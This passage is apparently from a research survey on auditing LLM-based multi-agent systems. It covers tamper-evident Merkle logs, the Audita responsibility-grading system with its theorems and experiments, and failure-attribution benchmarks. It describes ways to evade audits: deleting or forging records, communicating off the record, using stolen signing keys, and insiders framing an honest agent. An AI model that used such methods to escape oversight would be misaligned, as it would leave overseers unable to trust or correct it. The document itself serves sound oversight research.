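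A hash chain makes those proofs slow, because the auditor may have to read every entry between two points. Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree instead, which arranges the hashes in layers. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The logger hashes them to get A, B, D and F. It then hashes A with B to get C, D with F to get G, and C with G to get H, a single fingerprint for the whole log. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the logger sends that record with F and C, without sending records 1, 2 or 4. The auditor hashes record 3 to get D, hashes D with F to get G, and checks that hashing C with G gives H.

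The saving grows with the log. For 80 million events the tree has about 27 layers, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype could use 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The logger signs a new top hash each time it adds an event. An auditor with an old top hash and a new one can also ask for proof that the newer log still contains everything in the older one, unchanged.

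This does not prevent tampering, and detects it only if somebody checks. A logger that knows nobody will check a certain top hash can alter the events behind it. At least one auditor must be honest, and the auditors must compare the histories they receive in case the logger signs different ones for different people.

The guarantee also covers an event only once it has been logged correctly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* states as a corollary that signatures and hash chains on the entries a company submits cannot justify a finding that it complied, since it may have left out a violation. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. PeerReview partly addresses this problem because the machine at the other end of each message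 has a signed copy of the hash, so an omission goes unnoticed only if both machines hide it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) includes completeness in its definition of "agent nonrepudiation". Every action of a designated kind must have an entry that fixes which agent acted, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the order of events. If anyone, including the operator, later alters or denies one of these, a verifier must be able to reject and locate the altered entry. A record can meet this definition without showing that the agent had permission to act. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) leaves authorization to separate controls, since a hash shows only that a file existed and has not changed.

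### Messages that cite their causes

PeerReview can show that a machine broke a protocol, but not who caused a harm. Nor can it replay a language-model agent against a reference copy, because there is no such copy to define the correct output. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed a system for auditing groups of agents that command factory and warehouse robots. Audita's participants can be planners, tool agents, robot controllers or human supervisors. Each one signs its messages, which have the form

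*m* = (*a*, *π*, *C*, *φ*, *σ*).

Suppose a planner tells a robot cart to cross a corridor. The author *a* is the planner, and the payload *π* is the route. The citations *C* are the hashes of the messages the planner acted on, perhaps a request for parts and a sensor report. The committed effect *φ* is the change the command should bring about, here the cart's arrival on the far side. The signature *σ* covers all the other fields.

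With ordinary logs, an auditor often has to guess from the timing which message led to which action. In this system, the author of each command cites the messages that led to it, and the message system rejects any command without citations. Recipients sign a receipt for every delivery. At regular intervals, a recorder builds a Merkle tree over the latest messages and signs the top hash, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can each hold a copy.

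After an incident, Audita sorts the evidence into three groups. Messages that pass every check are certified. Messages that fail a check, for example because a signature is forged, are suspect. A message is missing if a citation, receipt or sealed tree refers to it but nobody can produce it. If someone deletes the sensor report, the planner's citation still points to the report's hash, and the seal still identifies the report's author. Audita bases its findings on the certified messages and treats missing ones as uncertainty.

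These checks establish who wrote a citation, but not whether it is true. In one of Du and Chen's examples, two planners each propose the same unsafe plan, and a dispatcher issues the command. Each planner receives a grade of 1/2 if the dispatcher cites both proposals, but if it cites only one, the cited planner receives 1 and the other 0. So a dispatcher that relied on both proposals but cited only one would clear a planner that helped cause the command. A language model may be unable to identify which of its inputs shaped its output, so for some systems the surrounding software might have to write the citations.

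### Grading the causes

The auditor first declares the outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person or a batch failing its quality test. Audita then traces the citations back from that outcome and tests each command it finds.

Audita first checks whether the command's committed effect happened and contributed to the harm, a test Du and Chen call the production gate. This excludes any command that never took effect, however reckless it was. Audita then grades the remaining commands by what would have had to be different for the harm not to occur.

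Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures causation by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet the votes together clearly caused the win. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number *N* of other changes that would make a given vote decisive, and set its degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1). Here five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so the degree is 1.

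Du and Chen use a later version of the same definition. The grade is

*ρ* = 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|),

where *X* is a minimal set of messages whose removal would have averted the harm, and *W* is a set of other facts that the auditor has to hold as they actually were for the test to work. The bars mean "the number of items in". A participant with several messages receives the highest grade that any of them earns.

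Suppose two planners each order a robot arm to speed up, and either order alone would have injured a worker. Removing just one order would not prevent the injury, but removing both would. *X* therefore contains two messages and *W* is empty, so each planner's grade is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. A method that removed only one message at a time would clear both planners.

Now suppose that one planner's order unlocks the arm, another planner's order starts it, and the injury happens only if both orders are given. Removing either order alone prevents the injury, so each order is a one-member set *X*. Each planner's grade is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

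Finally, suppose one planner orders the arm to speed up and a second planner sends an identical order to a locked actuator. The locked actuator never moves, so the production gate excludes the second order. The first planner's grade is 1 and the second's is 0. Audita may still report that the second planner broke a rule by issuing the order.

The grades in these cases add up to 1, 2 and 1. They need not add up to 1 because each measures how close that participant's action came to being decisive, and several actions can be decisive at once. In the 6–5 election the six winning votes add up to 6, and in the 11–0 election the eleven votes add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that a degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The grades do not measure shares of a total, so they would be the wrong basis for an insurer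 to divide a bill.

The travel company's email resembles the case of the two necessary orders, because correcting any one of several faults would have prevented the disclosure. The records agent and the drafting agent would each receive a grade of 1. These grades correctly identify both agents as causes but do not help the company decide what to fix. The template's required field would receive no grade unless someone had recorded the template as a message from its designer.

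The set *W* matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. To show that her throw was a cause, the investigator has to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. That adds one item to *W*, so Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Audita's production gate would remove Billy's throw before the grading, which suggests that Suzy would receive 1. The grade depends partly on how the investigator models the incident, even when nobody disputes the facts.

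**Omissions** need separate treatment because a halt that nobody ordered leaves no message to remove. Du and Chen have the operator register duties in advance, for example that the supervisor must halt the robots within a set time after a person enters. Without this register, everyone in the building could count as having failed to stop the robot. If no halt comes, the analysis treats its absence as a fact attributed to the supervisor. The counterfactual test then inserts the halt that the duty required. If this would have prevented the injury, the supervisor's grade is 1, and so is the grade of whoever ordered the robot to move.

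Because so many participants can have a grade of 1, Audita also reports whether each one broke a duty. It finds a participant culpable only if that participant broke a duty and has a grade above zero. In the last example, only the supervisor meets both conditions. An agent that faithfully passed on somebody else's bad instruction receives a grade and a note that it was a "conduit". Chockler and Halpern address the same problem by basing blame on what each person knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Audita uses duties instead of knowledge because a program can check from the record whether a duty was broken.

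Before Audita reports a cause, it reruns the incident without the messages in *X* and checks that the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance. If the risk does not fall by that margin, Audita withholds the finding. An exact rerun establishes a plausible cause as a fact about the system that the auditor ran. However, in the simulated attacks described below, removing a message also removes the commands that cited it. Such a rerun relies on the citations being accurate, and rerunning the agents themselves would be a harder test.

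### What the theorems rule out

Some of Du and Chen's results cover tampering with the record after an incident. A forged message fails its signature check and does not change the verdict, while a deletion widens the verdict to a range. If someone deletes one of the two orders that were each enough to cause the injury, the other planner's grade becomes "between 1/2 and 1", because the surviving evidence no longer rules out that this planner acted alone. Deletion never raises the bottom of the range. Under a property Du and Chen call "no silent exoneration", a culprit who destroys evidence may lower the bottom of its own range, but the top stays at least as high as its original grade, and the report lists the missing items and their authors.

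An insider with a valid key does better to misbehave during the run than to tamper with the record. Suppose a malicious agent issues a dangerous command if the planner's routine message arrives, citing that message, and otherwise behaves normally. The planner sends the message, and somebody gets hurt. The injury would not have happened without the message, so the planner's grade is 1. Every signature is valid, and the replay is accurate because the planner's message really was a cause.

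In a second attack, the attacker does not need to cause the harm. Suppose a robot is speeding and the attacker was due to send a cart into its path, so a collision would have happened whatever the honest planner did. The attacker holds its cart back. The robot can now hit only the honest planner's cart, which is on a route that the planner's duties allow, so the collision now depends on the honest planner.

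Improving the record cannot block these attacks, because the record is already accurate. The attacks still can't make the planner culpable, because Audita finds a breach only in a participant's own signed conduct, judged against its duties and the certified messages available to it. Other agents' accusations do not count. By Theorem 1, an agent that complied with its duties is therefore never found culpable, whatever the others do. Du and Chen acknowledge that this follows from how they built the system. The restriction is necessary because a judgment based on causation alone would have found the planner culpable in these attacks.

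They also proved that Audita can trace this kind of framing if the operator has declared a reference policy for each agent, stating how it ought to behave. Audita looks for the smallest set of departures from those policies that made the victim's action decisive, and grades the agents responsible. Another theorem shows that an attacker cannot turn this procedure against a harmless bystander. A supervisor whose justified halt happened to expose the victim to harm might receive a grade for involvement, but would not be found culpable of framing.

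Theorem 4 limits what any auditor, human or machine, can do when judging each agent from the record alone. No standard of breach can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because an agent can follow every duty, reason consistently and still give a wrong answer that causes harm. If, in addition, a rule-following agent could have argued its way to any given answer, a standard that met both requirements would also reveal whether each answer was right, so the auditor would have to be able to check the answers to the agents' own task.

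Du and Chen conclude that an auditor should not assign blame for honest mistakes, as in the law of negligence. This is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the list of duties. When they changed only the standard and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. If the travel company had told its drafting agent only to fill every required field from the shared workspace, the agent would have complied by using the medical note. The same limit applies to the machine-checked proofs described in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026). A proof that an agent's action met a condition such as "the file belongs to the user" can be valid even if that is the wrong condition to check.

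### Experiments on maths problems and simulated robots

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of agents that solved problems from GSM8K, a public set of school-level maths questions. The group had a planner, three parallel solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, all running on open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-72B. The aggregator had a declared duty to combine the solvers' answers in a specified way. They planted the kinds of faults that earlier research had found in multi-agent systems, and generated three sets of 480 cases.

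These produced 145 adverse incidents for which Du and Chen report causes. In 138 of them, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the solver made the error and the aggregator failed to filter it out. A method that can identify only one cause would therefore have missed a cause in nearly every incident. Du and Chen give the share of incidents with joint causes as 95–98% across the three sets, but their count for one set is 43 out of 47, or 91%.

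The main measure was responsibility error, the total difference between the grades a method reports and the true ones. The baselines were an AI model acting as a judge, a method that removes one step at a time, and Shapley values, which average a participant's effect over different combinations of the others.

| Method | Error on GSM8K | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the whole trace at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |
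| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita with duties but no correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |

Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because it then blamed fewer honest mistakes, which the reference grades do not count as culpable. Without duties, it did no better than removing one step at a time. Audita's advantage over Shapley values was small and depended on the model. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Audita had the larger error, 0.111 compared with 0.041 for Shapley values.

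Du and Chen's CulpaBench contains more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a building with several robots. They based its causal patterns mostly on 42 public records of robot accidents, and each pattern has known grades. The averages in the table cover five patterns with 300 incidents each. Audita recovered all the grades exactly. The hardest pair of incidents for the other methods had identical transcripts, but a second command took effect in one incident and went to a locked actuator in the other.

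In another 300 incidents, an event in the environment was the cause and nobody was responsible. Audita blamed no one in these cases, but the AI judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In a further 74 incidents, a robot started during maintenance because nobody had ordered a halt. Audita identified the omission in all of them. The judges blamed an innocent participant in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed, as a candidate, the supervisor that had not ordered the halt.

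Du and Chen computed the reference grades from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, but with a separately written program. Audita's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it calculates responsibility correctly under that definition, but not that a court or an engineer would divide responsibility in the same way. The AI judges also had to answer in a format that permits only one culprit, which accounts for some of their errors. Du and Chen took the pattern with two commands that were each sufficient from legal and philosophical writing, and it did not occur in any of the 42 accident records.

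Du and Chen also attacked the system. Forged messages left Audita's verdict unchanged, but on an unsigned copy of the same record they raised the error to 0.365 and framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. Deletions in 450 more trials never pushed the true grade outside the reported range. In 600 incidents with malicious insiders, the victim's grade for involvement rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the trials confirm that the program does what the proofs require but don't show how it would perform against other kinds of attack.

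The time needed to search for causes roughly doubled with each additional command that might have interacted, from 0.92 seconds with eight commands to 62 seconds with fourteen. If that continued, thirty commands would take about seven weeks. Storage needs are small, at 118 KB per incident.

### When an assumption fails

The guarantees depend on the assumptions that the auditor can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key.

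**Exact replay** requires the same model weights, random seeds, tools and surroundings. Du and Chen ran replays one at a time because even running two at once on the same server can change how numbers are rounded. A company that rents a model usually can't replay a run exactly, and the supplier may have changed the model since the incident. In that case, Audita repeats the run many times with and without the suspected cause and compares how often the harm occurs. By Du and Chen's formula, with 100 runs of each kind and a 5% risk of error, Audita reports a cause only if the harm occurs about 30 percentage points less often without it, on top of the chosen margin. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the figure is about 9 points, so weak causes would still go unreported. Audita also scores how closely the new actions match the recorded ones, since a low match means that the auditor is no longer testing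 the same system. The experiments all used open-weight models, and an auditor can't rerun the decisions of a person such as the travel company's employee. Audita has no clear advantage over AI judges on logs that nobody can rerun, such as those in the Who&When benchmark.

The travel company would break the **recorded channel** assumption, because the medical note travelled through the shared workspace. Unless the company recorded that traffic too, Audita would find no path from the records agent to the email and might clear the agent. Du and Chen measured this kind of loss by moving 31% of the coordination between agents off the record. On average, 0.157 of responsibility became invisible, but in 1,200 trials Audita never assigned anyone too much responsibility. They therefore clear a participant only "on the certified evidence", with a stated remainder of doubt. They could calculate the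 remainder because they knew how much they had hidden, which an investigator of a real incident would not know.

A signature identifies an agent only if the agent's key is safe. If a thief uses the mail agent's key to send a forbidden email, the record will show the mail agent breaking its duty, and Theorem 1 will not protect it. The same could happen without a theft if one program signs for all four agents. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, moves the keys from the agents to a separate signer, which records each call in a Merkle log and attaches proofs from that log to the message. If one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, the recipient can check that the request traces back to terms that a named person approved, and that no agent broadened them on the way. A compromised agent could not forge such a request on its own. But everyone has to trust the signer,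 and the company under audit may be its operator.

The results on tampering also apply only after the recorder has sealed a batch of messages, and somebody who controls the recorder could delete a message before then. Sealing batches more often and using several independent recorders make this harder.

If one of these assumptions fails, the verdict may still be correct, but it is no longer proven. Without exact replay, a reported cause is a statistical finding. If agents communicated off the record, findings against a participant may still hold, but the auditor can't fully clear anyone. If somebody stole a key, even a finding of culpability against the key's owner is open to doubt. The record can't show whether the assumptions held, since signatures made with a stolen key look the same as the owner's. The auditor needs other evidence, such as key access logs and a test of whether the agents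 could reach each other by another route.

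## Benchmark tests: can automated auditors find the fault?

Audita relies on agents to cite the messages they acted on. Ordinary traces lack these citations, so an auditor has to work out from the text which message led to which action. Researchers test whether AI models can do this with a task called failure attribution, in which a model is given the trace of a failed run and must identify which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step.

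*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the exact step where the fault occurred, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve, because an agent may act a dozen times in one run and the model doesn't have to identify which of those actions was at fault.

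### A trace with a misleading error

Suppose that a customer asks the travel company's system to book the latest train that reaches Geneva by 14:00 on a Sunday. The trace is invented:

1. The planner asks the search agent for the latest suitable train.
2. The search agent opens the weekday timetable and reports a train at 10:12 that arrives at 13:40.
3. The planner tells the booking agent to book the 10:12.
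4. The booking agent tries, and the booking tool returns an error: no such service on this date.
5. The booking agent books the next train instead, which arrives at 14:40.
6. The reply agent tells the customer that the booking is confirmed.

The trouble began when the search agent read the wrong timetable. The Sunday timetable would have shown a train that arrives at 13:10, and the booking would have gone through. The booking agent appears to be at fault because it chose the late train and the only error message is at step 4.

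The standard definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake in a run *τ* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0,

where *τ*′ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The train trace has two decisive errors. Correcting step 2 would have saved the booking, but so would correcting step 5, if the booking agent had reported the problem and the planner had ordered a new search. The benchmark's rule is to take the earliest decisive error, so the official answer is the search agent at step 2. Someone who thinks that a booking agent should never swap trains without asking would say step 5, and would have a point.

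In real traces, too, later steps can look worse than the mistake that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". They show a run in which an agent makes a wrong click at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover.

### Who&When, the starting point in 2025

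Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs, each an attempt to answer a question. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for that question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with agents for jobs such as web browsing and reading files. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public tests for AI assistants.

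Three experts divided the traces among themselves and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, noting which labels they were unsure of. They then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, and checked each other's work. This took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The definition concerns what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the labels come from reading logs. Each label is therefore a careful opinion about a run that never took place, and a model that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

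Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o, the same model the audited agents ran on. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake and repeats this with that half until one step is left.

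All-at-once prompting was best at naming the agent, with a score of 53.5%, and step-by-step prompting was best at finding the step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt. Random guessing finds the step 11.6% of the time on the same average, so step-by-step prompting was barely better than chance at this task, and all-at-once prompting was worse than chance.

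The train trace shows how step-by-step prompting can go wrong. At step 2, the train looks plausible and nothing indicates an error, so the model moves on to the next step. At step 4, it reaches an error message and attributes the fault to the booking agent.

Long traces were much harder to audit, and every method's step accuracy was close to zero on Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps. All-at-once prompting scores 43.1% on the Magentic-One runs if an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, which could save time for a person who then reads the surrounding steps. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across those runs. That result could help a developer choose which agent to repair, but it would not help a customer who wants to know what happened to one booking.

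### Results on the same data in 2026

Later methods do much better, mostly because they train a model for the job or narrow down what the model has to consider. AgenTracer is a small attributor model. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained it from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, using reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

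*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the steps whose information fed into it. In the train trace, this path leads from the confirmation through the booking to the planner's instruction and the search agent's report. A model then reads forward along the path and notes where an error first appears, where later steps pass it on and where an agent corrects it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, here probably steps 2 and 5, and the model judges whether a small repair to each would have saved the run. Liao and colleagues call this last stage counterfactual verification, but the model only predicts the result of each repair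 without rerunning the system, much as the experts did when they wrote the labels.

FAMAS, by contrast, reruns the task many times and uses the repetitions to rank the suspicious actions. This takes a lot of compute and requires the correct answer, which an auditor often doesn't have.

In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved failure attribution by showing the model less of the trace. They trained a neural network, DuoTrace, on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. Given a failed run, it picks out the most unusual 20% of steps, adds the steps that called them and the steps they called, and passes only those to the model that attributes the failure. DuoTrace improved all six attribution methods they tried it with. The best was CORRECT, which gives the model patterns from earlier labelled failures.

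The table gives percentages. The columns for all runs show averages of the two groups, weighted by size, and the two rows for 2025 are for prompts without the correct answer.

| Method | Agent, all runs | Step, all runs | Step, Magentic-One | Step, CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.7 | 14.4 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| All-at-once, GPT-4o (2025) | 51.9 | 10.4 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o (2025) | 28.1 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
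| GPT-5 with a direct prompt | 44.6 | 16.3 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| FAMAS (needs the correct answer) | 57.6 | 29.3 | 41.4 | 23.8 |
| AgenTracer | 63.6 | 32.1 | 20.7 | 37.3 |
| CORRECT | 62.5 | 41.9 | 20.7 | 51.6 |
| EMFA | 69.0 | 44.6 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3 | 50.0 | 31.0 | 58.7 |

The best combination identifies the right agent in almost three-quarters of the runs and the exact step in half, a large gain in little more than a year. A newer model alone does not explain the gain, since GPT-5 with a direct prompt was worse at identifying the agent than GPT-4o had been. On the longer Magentic-One runs, even the best methods still find the exact step less than half the time.

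The order of the top rows means little. EMFA leads an earlier method called CHIEF by 3.45 percentage points on Magentic-One, which is a difference of two runs out of 58. Liao and colleagues describe EMFA's step accuracy as the best on the benchmark, but their comparison leaves out CORRECT, which scores higher on the CaptainAgent runs. Scores also change when other people run the same method. Liao and colleagues list CHIEF at 29.3% for Magentic-One and 45.6% for CaptainAgent, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 14.9% and 25.9% when they ran it with GPT-4o on half of the data.

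Their own method, SOAP, tackles downstream contamination with arithmetic. An open-weight model reads the trace, and a program gives each step a score *S* for how far the model's internal representation of it departs from common patterns. The program then computes

adjusted score = *S* + *γB*,

where *B* is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each one draws on the step in question, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the failed booking at step 4 of the train trace scores 0.9 on its own and the search agent's report at step 2 scores only 0.5. If *B* is 0.8 for step 2 and 0.3 for step 4, and *γ* is 1, step 2 rises to 1.3 and overtakes step 4 at 1.2. With a model of only 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the step in 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs and 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs in its test half. The first figure is about 10 runs out of 29.

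Newer benchmarks have more data. Who&When Pro has 1,750 text-only runs from multi-agent systems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only those runs because attribution on the single-agent runs is "nearly saturated", which suggests that the remaining difficulty is in the interaction between agents. On TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), SOAP with the same small model found the faulty step in 35.7% of CaptainAgent runs and 23.2% of Magentic-One runs.

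### Scoring well without reading the trace

A model can also look skilful because the labelled faults tend to fall at particular steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared attribution methods with rules that ignore the content of the trace, such as "always name the last step". On the Magentic-One part of Who&When, this rule is right 12% of the time, more often than any of the three prompting methods from 2025. On the CaptainAgent part, "always name the first step" scores 15.9%. CORRECT scores 51.6%, more than three times as high, so the recent progress on that part is real.

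The result was worse on their own test set, in which a single agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. On three of the five groups of runs, always naming the last step as the fault was right 67–96% of the time and beat every method they tried, including GPT-4o as a judge. Most of these failures were omissions in which the agent gave up and handed the customer to a person. By convention, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run.

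GPT-4o tended to name an earlier cause instead, which an auditor might well find more useful. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to another judge model, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

They also used replay to check whether each of 596 failures had a decisive step, meaning an action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 did. The share depends heavily on the task, and was 87.4% in a set of telecom support runs. In failures such as those where the agent stopped too soon, an auditor who names a decisive step is inventing one.

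### Several errors and several opinions

Most failed runs contain more than one mistake. In TRAIL, a benchmark in which people marked every error in a trace, Naagarajan and Streif counted an average of 4.01 marked errors per trace across 143 traces, and 81.1% of the traces had more than one. People who must choose a single cause of failure from such a trace may disagree.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps cause a failure. The study collected 289 runs from the same two sources as Who&When, and three experts independently marked every step that helped to cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and 56.1% had a mark from just one expert. The paper gives the example of a task that one analyst expects the agents to begin with a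 web search, while another thinks it reasonable to begin by writing code, so the two will disagree about which step was the first mistake.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore keeps all the experts' opinions and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. Models are scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their ranking matches this one, with most weight on the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on the automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models are good at this task and that earlier benchmarks understated their ability.

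That is partly right, because a model that names step 5 of the train trace deserves some credit and Who&When gives it none. But 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement on the system with longer traces. Some of the disagreement may also come from oversight, since an expert who spends half an hour on a long trace will miss things. *DeFA* (2026) notes a compromise in Who&When Pro, where some runs have several acceptable answers.

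MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), classifies failures of multi-agent systems by kind, not location. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that it has 14 failure modes, based on more than 1,600 traces, and that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. In and colleagues point out that MAST labels whole runs, so it can't be used to score answers about individual steps. In the train example, a coordination label would draw attention to the booking agent's failure to tell the planner about the error, which "search agent, step 2" leaves out.

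A model with a simple prompt does poorly when it has to identify both the faulty step and the kind of failure at once. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), such a model found the right step in only 2–4% of the runs in the AgentErrata dataset and the right kind of failure in 18–21%. A method that first summarised the agents' behaviour in a structured form raised these figures to 28–31% and 42–46%.

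### What the tests take for granted

All these benchmarks begin with a run already known to have failed. In practice, the auditor may have thousands of runs and no complaints about any of them. Naagarajan and Streif asked an AI judge which of 660 customer-service runs had failed, and it marked 99% of them as failed. About 90% really had, but the judge's confidence did not help identify which ones. Their own detector did better by measuring how far the agent's internal activations differed from those in successful runs. An outside auditor would rarely have access to these activations, and most alarms would still be false if failures were rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs had failed and the detector were set to flag 10% of the successful ones, it would raise about 127 alarms, based on the precision they report, and about 32 would be real. If only 10 runs had failed, about 6 of 105 alarms would be real.

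Attribution models tend to assign blame even when nobody is at fault. The AI judges in Du and Chen's simulations named a culprit in accidents that no agent had caused.

Most of the tests also count a run as failed only if it got the task wrong. The travel company's email to the customer with the changed booking would have passed because it went out with the correct booking details. To catch the leaked medical note, the auditor would need a rule about disclosure and would need to count a breach of that rule as a failure.

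Du and Chen object that existing attribution methods must assume their logs are genuine. If someone deleted step 2 from the train trace, the planner would appear to have picked the 10:12 by itself, and even an auditor that read the log perfectly would blame the planner. A benchmark score measures how well a model reads a genuine trace, so an investigator can rely on the score only after checking by other means that the trace is genuine.

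### An auditor that scores the whole run

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader tool, built during an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It scores the trace of a finished run from 0 to 100 on ten measures, including plan quality, tool choice and whether the final answer matches what the tools returned. It then identifies the stage responsible for any failure and combines the scores into one measure of trust.

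Nag and colleagues tested it on five models, running each model once on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest at 95.1, followed by GPT-5 at 80.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored all the traces, which they acknowledge as a limitation. It may still have been the best model, but scores from a single judge are not enough to establish that.

The trip-planning task was a control with no attack in it, but AgentAudit classified both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as having knowingly carried out a malicious instruction there, even though it gave them trust scores of 91 and 90. A person who saw only the classification would be misled. Nag and colleagues list the causes that AgentAudit named for each failure but don't report how often it was right.

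AgentAudit so far covers only single agents. Nag and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work, which they say would need to examine messages between agents, delegation, coordination failures and the consistency of shared memory. These are the main places to look in the travel company's case.

### For and against automated auditors

The most convincing argument for using AI auditors is the volume of runs to check. The MP-Bench experts needed an average of 31 minutes for each run of the hand-built system. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such failures a day would need more than 500 hours of expert reading a day. That assumes one reader per run, and in MP-Bench a single expert missed much of what the other two marked. Naagarajan and Streif's automated detector takes about a millisecond per run, although it only ranks runs for someone else to examine.

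Consistency is a weaker argument for automated auditors than it seems. When a model's output includes some randomness, its answers vary between readings of the same trace. Although In and colleagues recommend this randomness because it brings out different views, most models in their data lost less than 0.02 points without it, so a company that wants repeatable answers can usually turn it off with little loss in score. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, however, and a model that overlooks weekday timetables will overlook them in every trace.

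This makes shared blind spots the main worry, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula suggests. In and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model disagreed much less than answers from different models. Asking three different models once each worked better than asking one model three times. On the hand-built system, the best trio scored 0.50 and the best single model 0.44. The best trios used models from different developers, which supports the advice to combine models this way.

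It is less clear how much harm comes from using the same model as both agent and auditor. Who&When's agents ran on GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o was also the best of four models that Liao and colleagues tried as EMFA's underlying model. If shared blind spots were the main source of error, one would expect GPT-4o to have done worse. The result does not rule out shared blind spots, however, because Liao and colleagues may have designed EMFA around GPT-4o.

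An auditor's errors are hard to detect because a wrong attribution can come with a sensible explanation. "The booking agent ignored an error message and chose a late train" is true, and a busy manager might look no further. Checking the attribution means reading the trace, which is the work the automated auditor was meant to save. If the system can be replayed, a better check is to correct the step the auditor named and see whether the run succeeds. MP-Bench scores explanations with GPT-5.1, which was also one of the models being tested. GPT-5.1 gave its own explanations the highest mark on the generated systems (8.25 out of 10, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.23) but scored Claude's higher on the hand-built one. Two other judge models produced much the same rankings, so there is little sign that GPT-5.1's scores were biased towards its own explanations.

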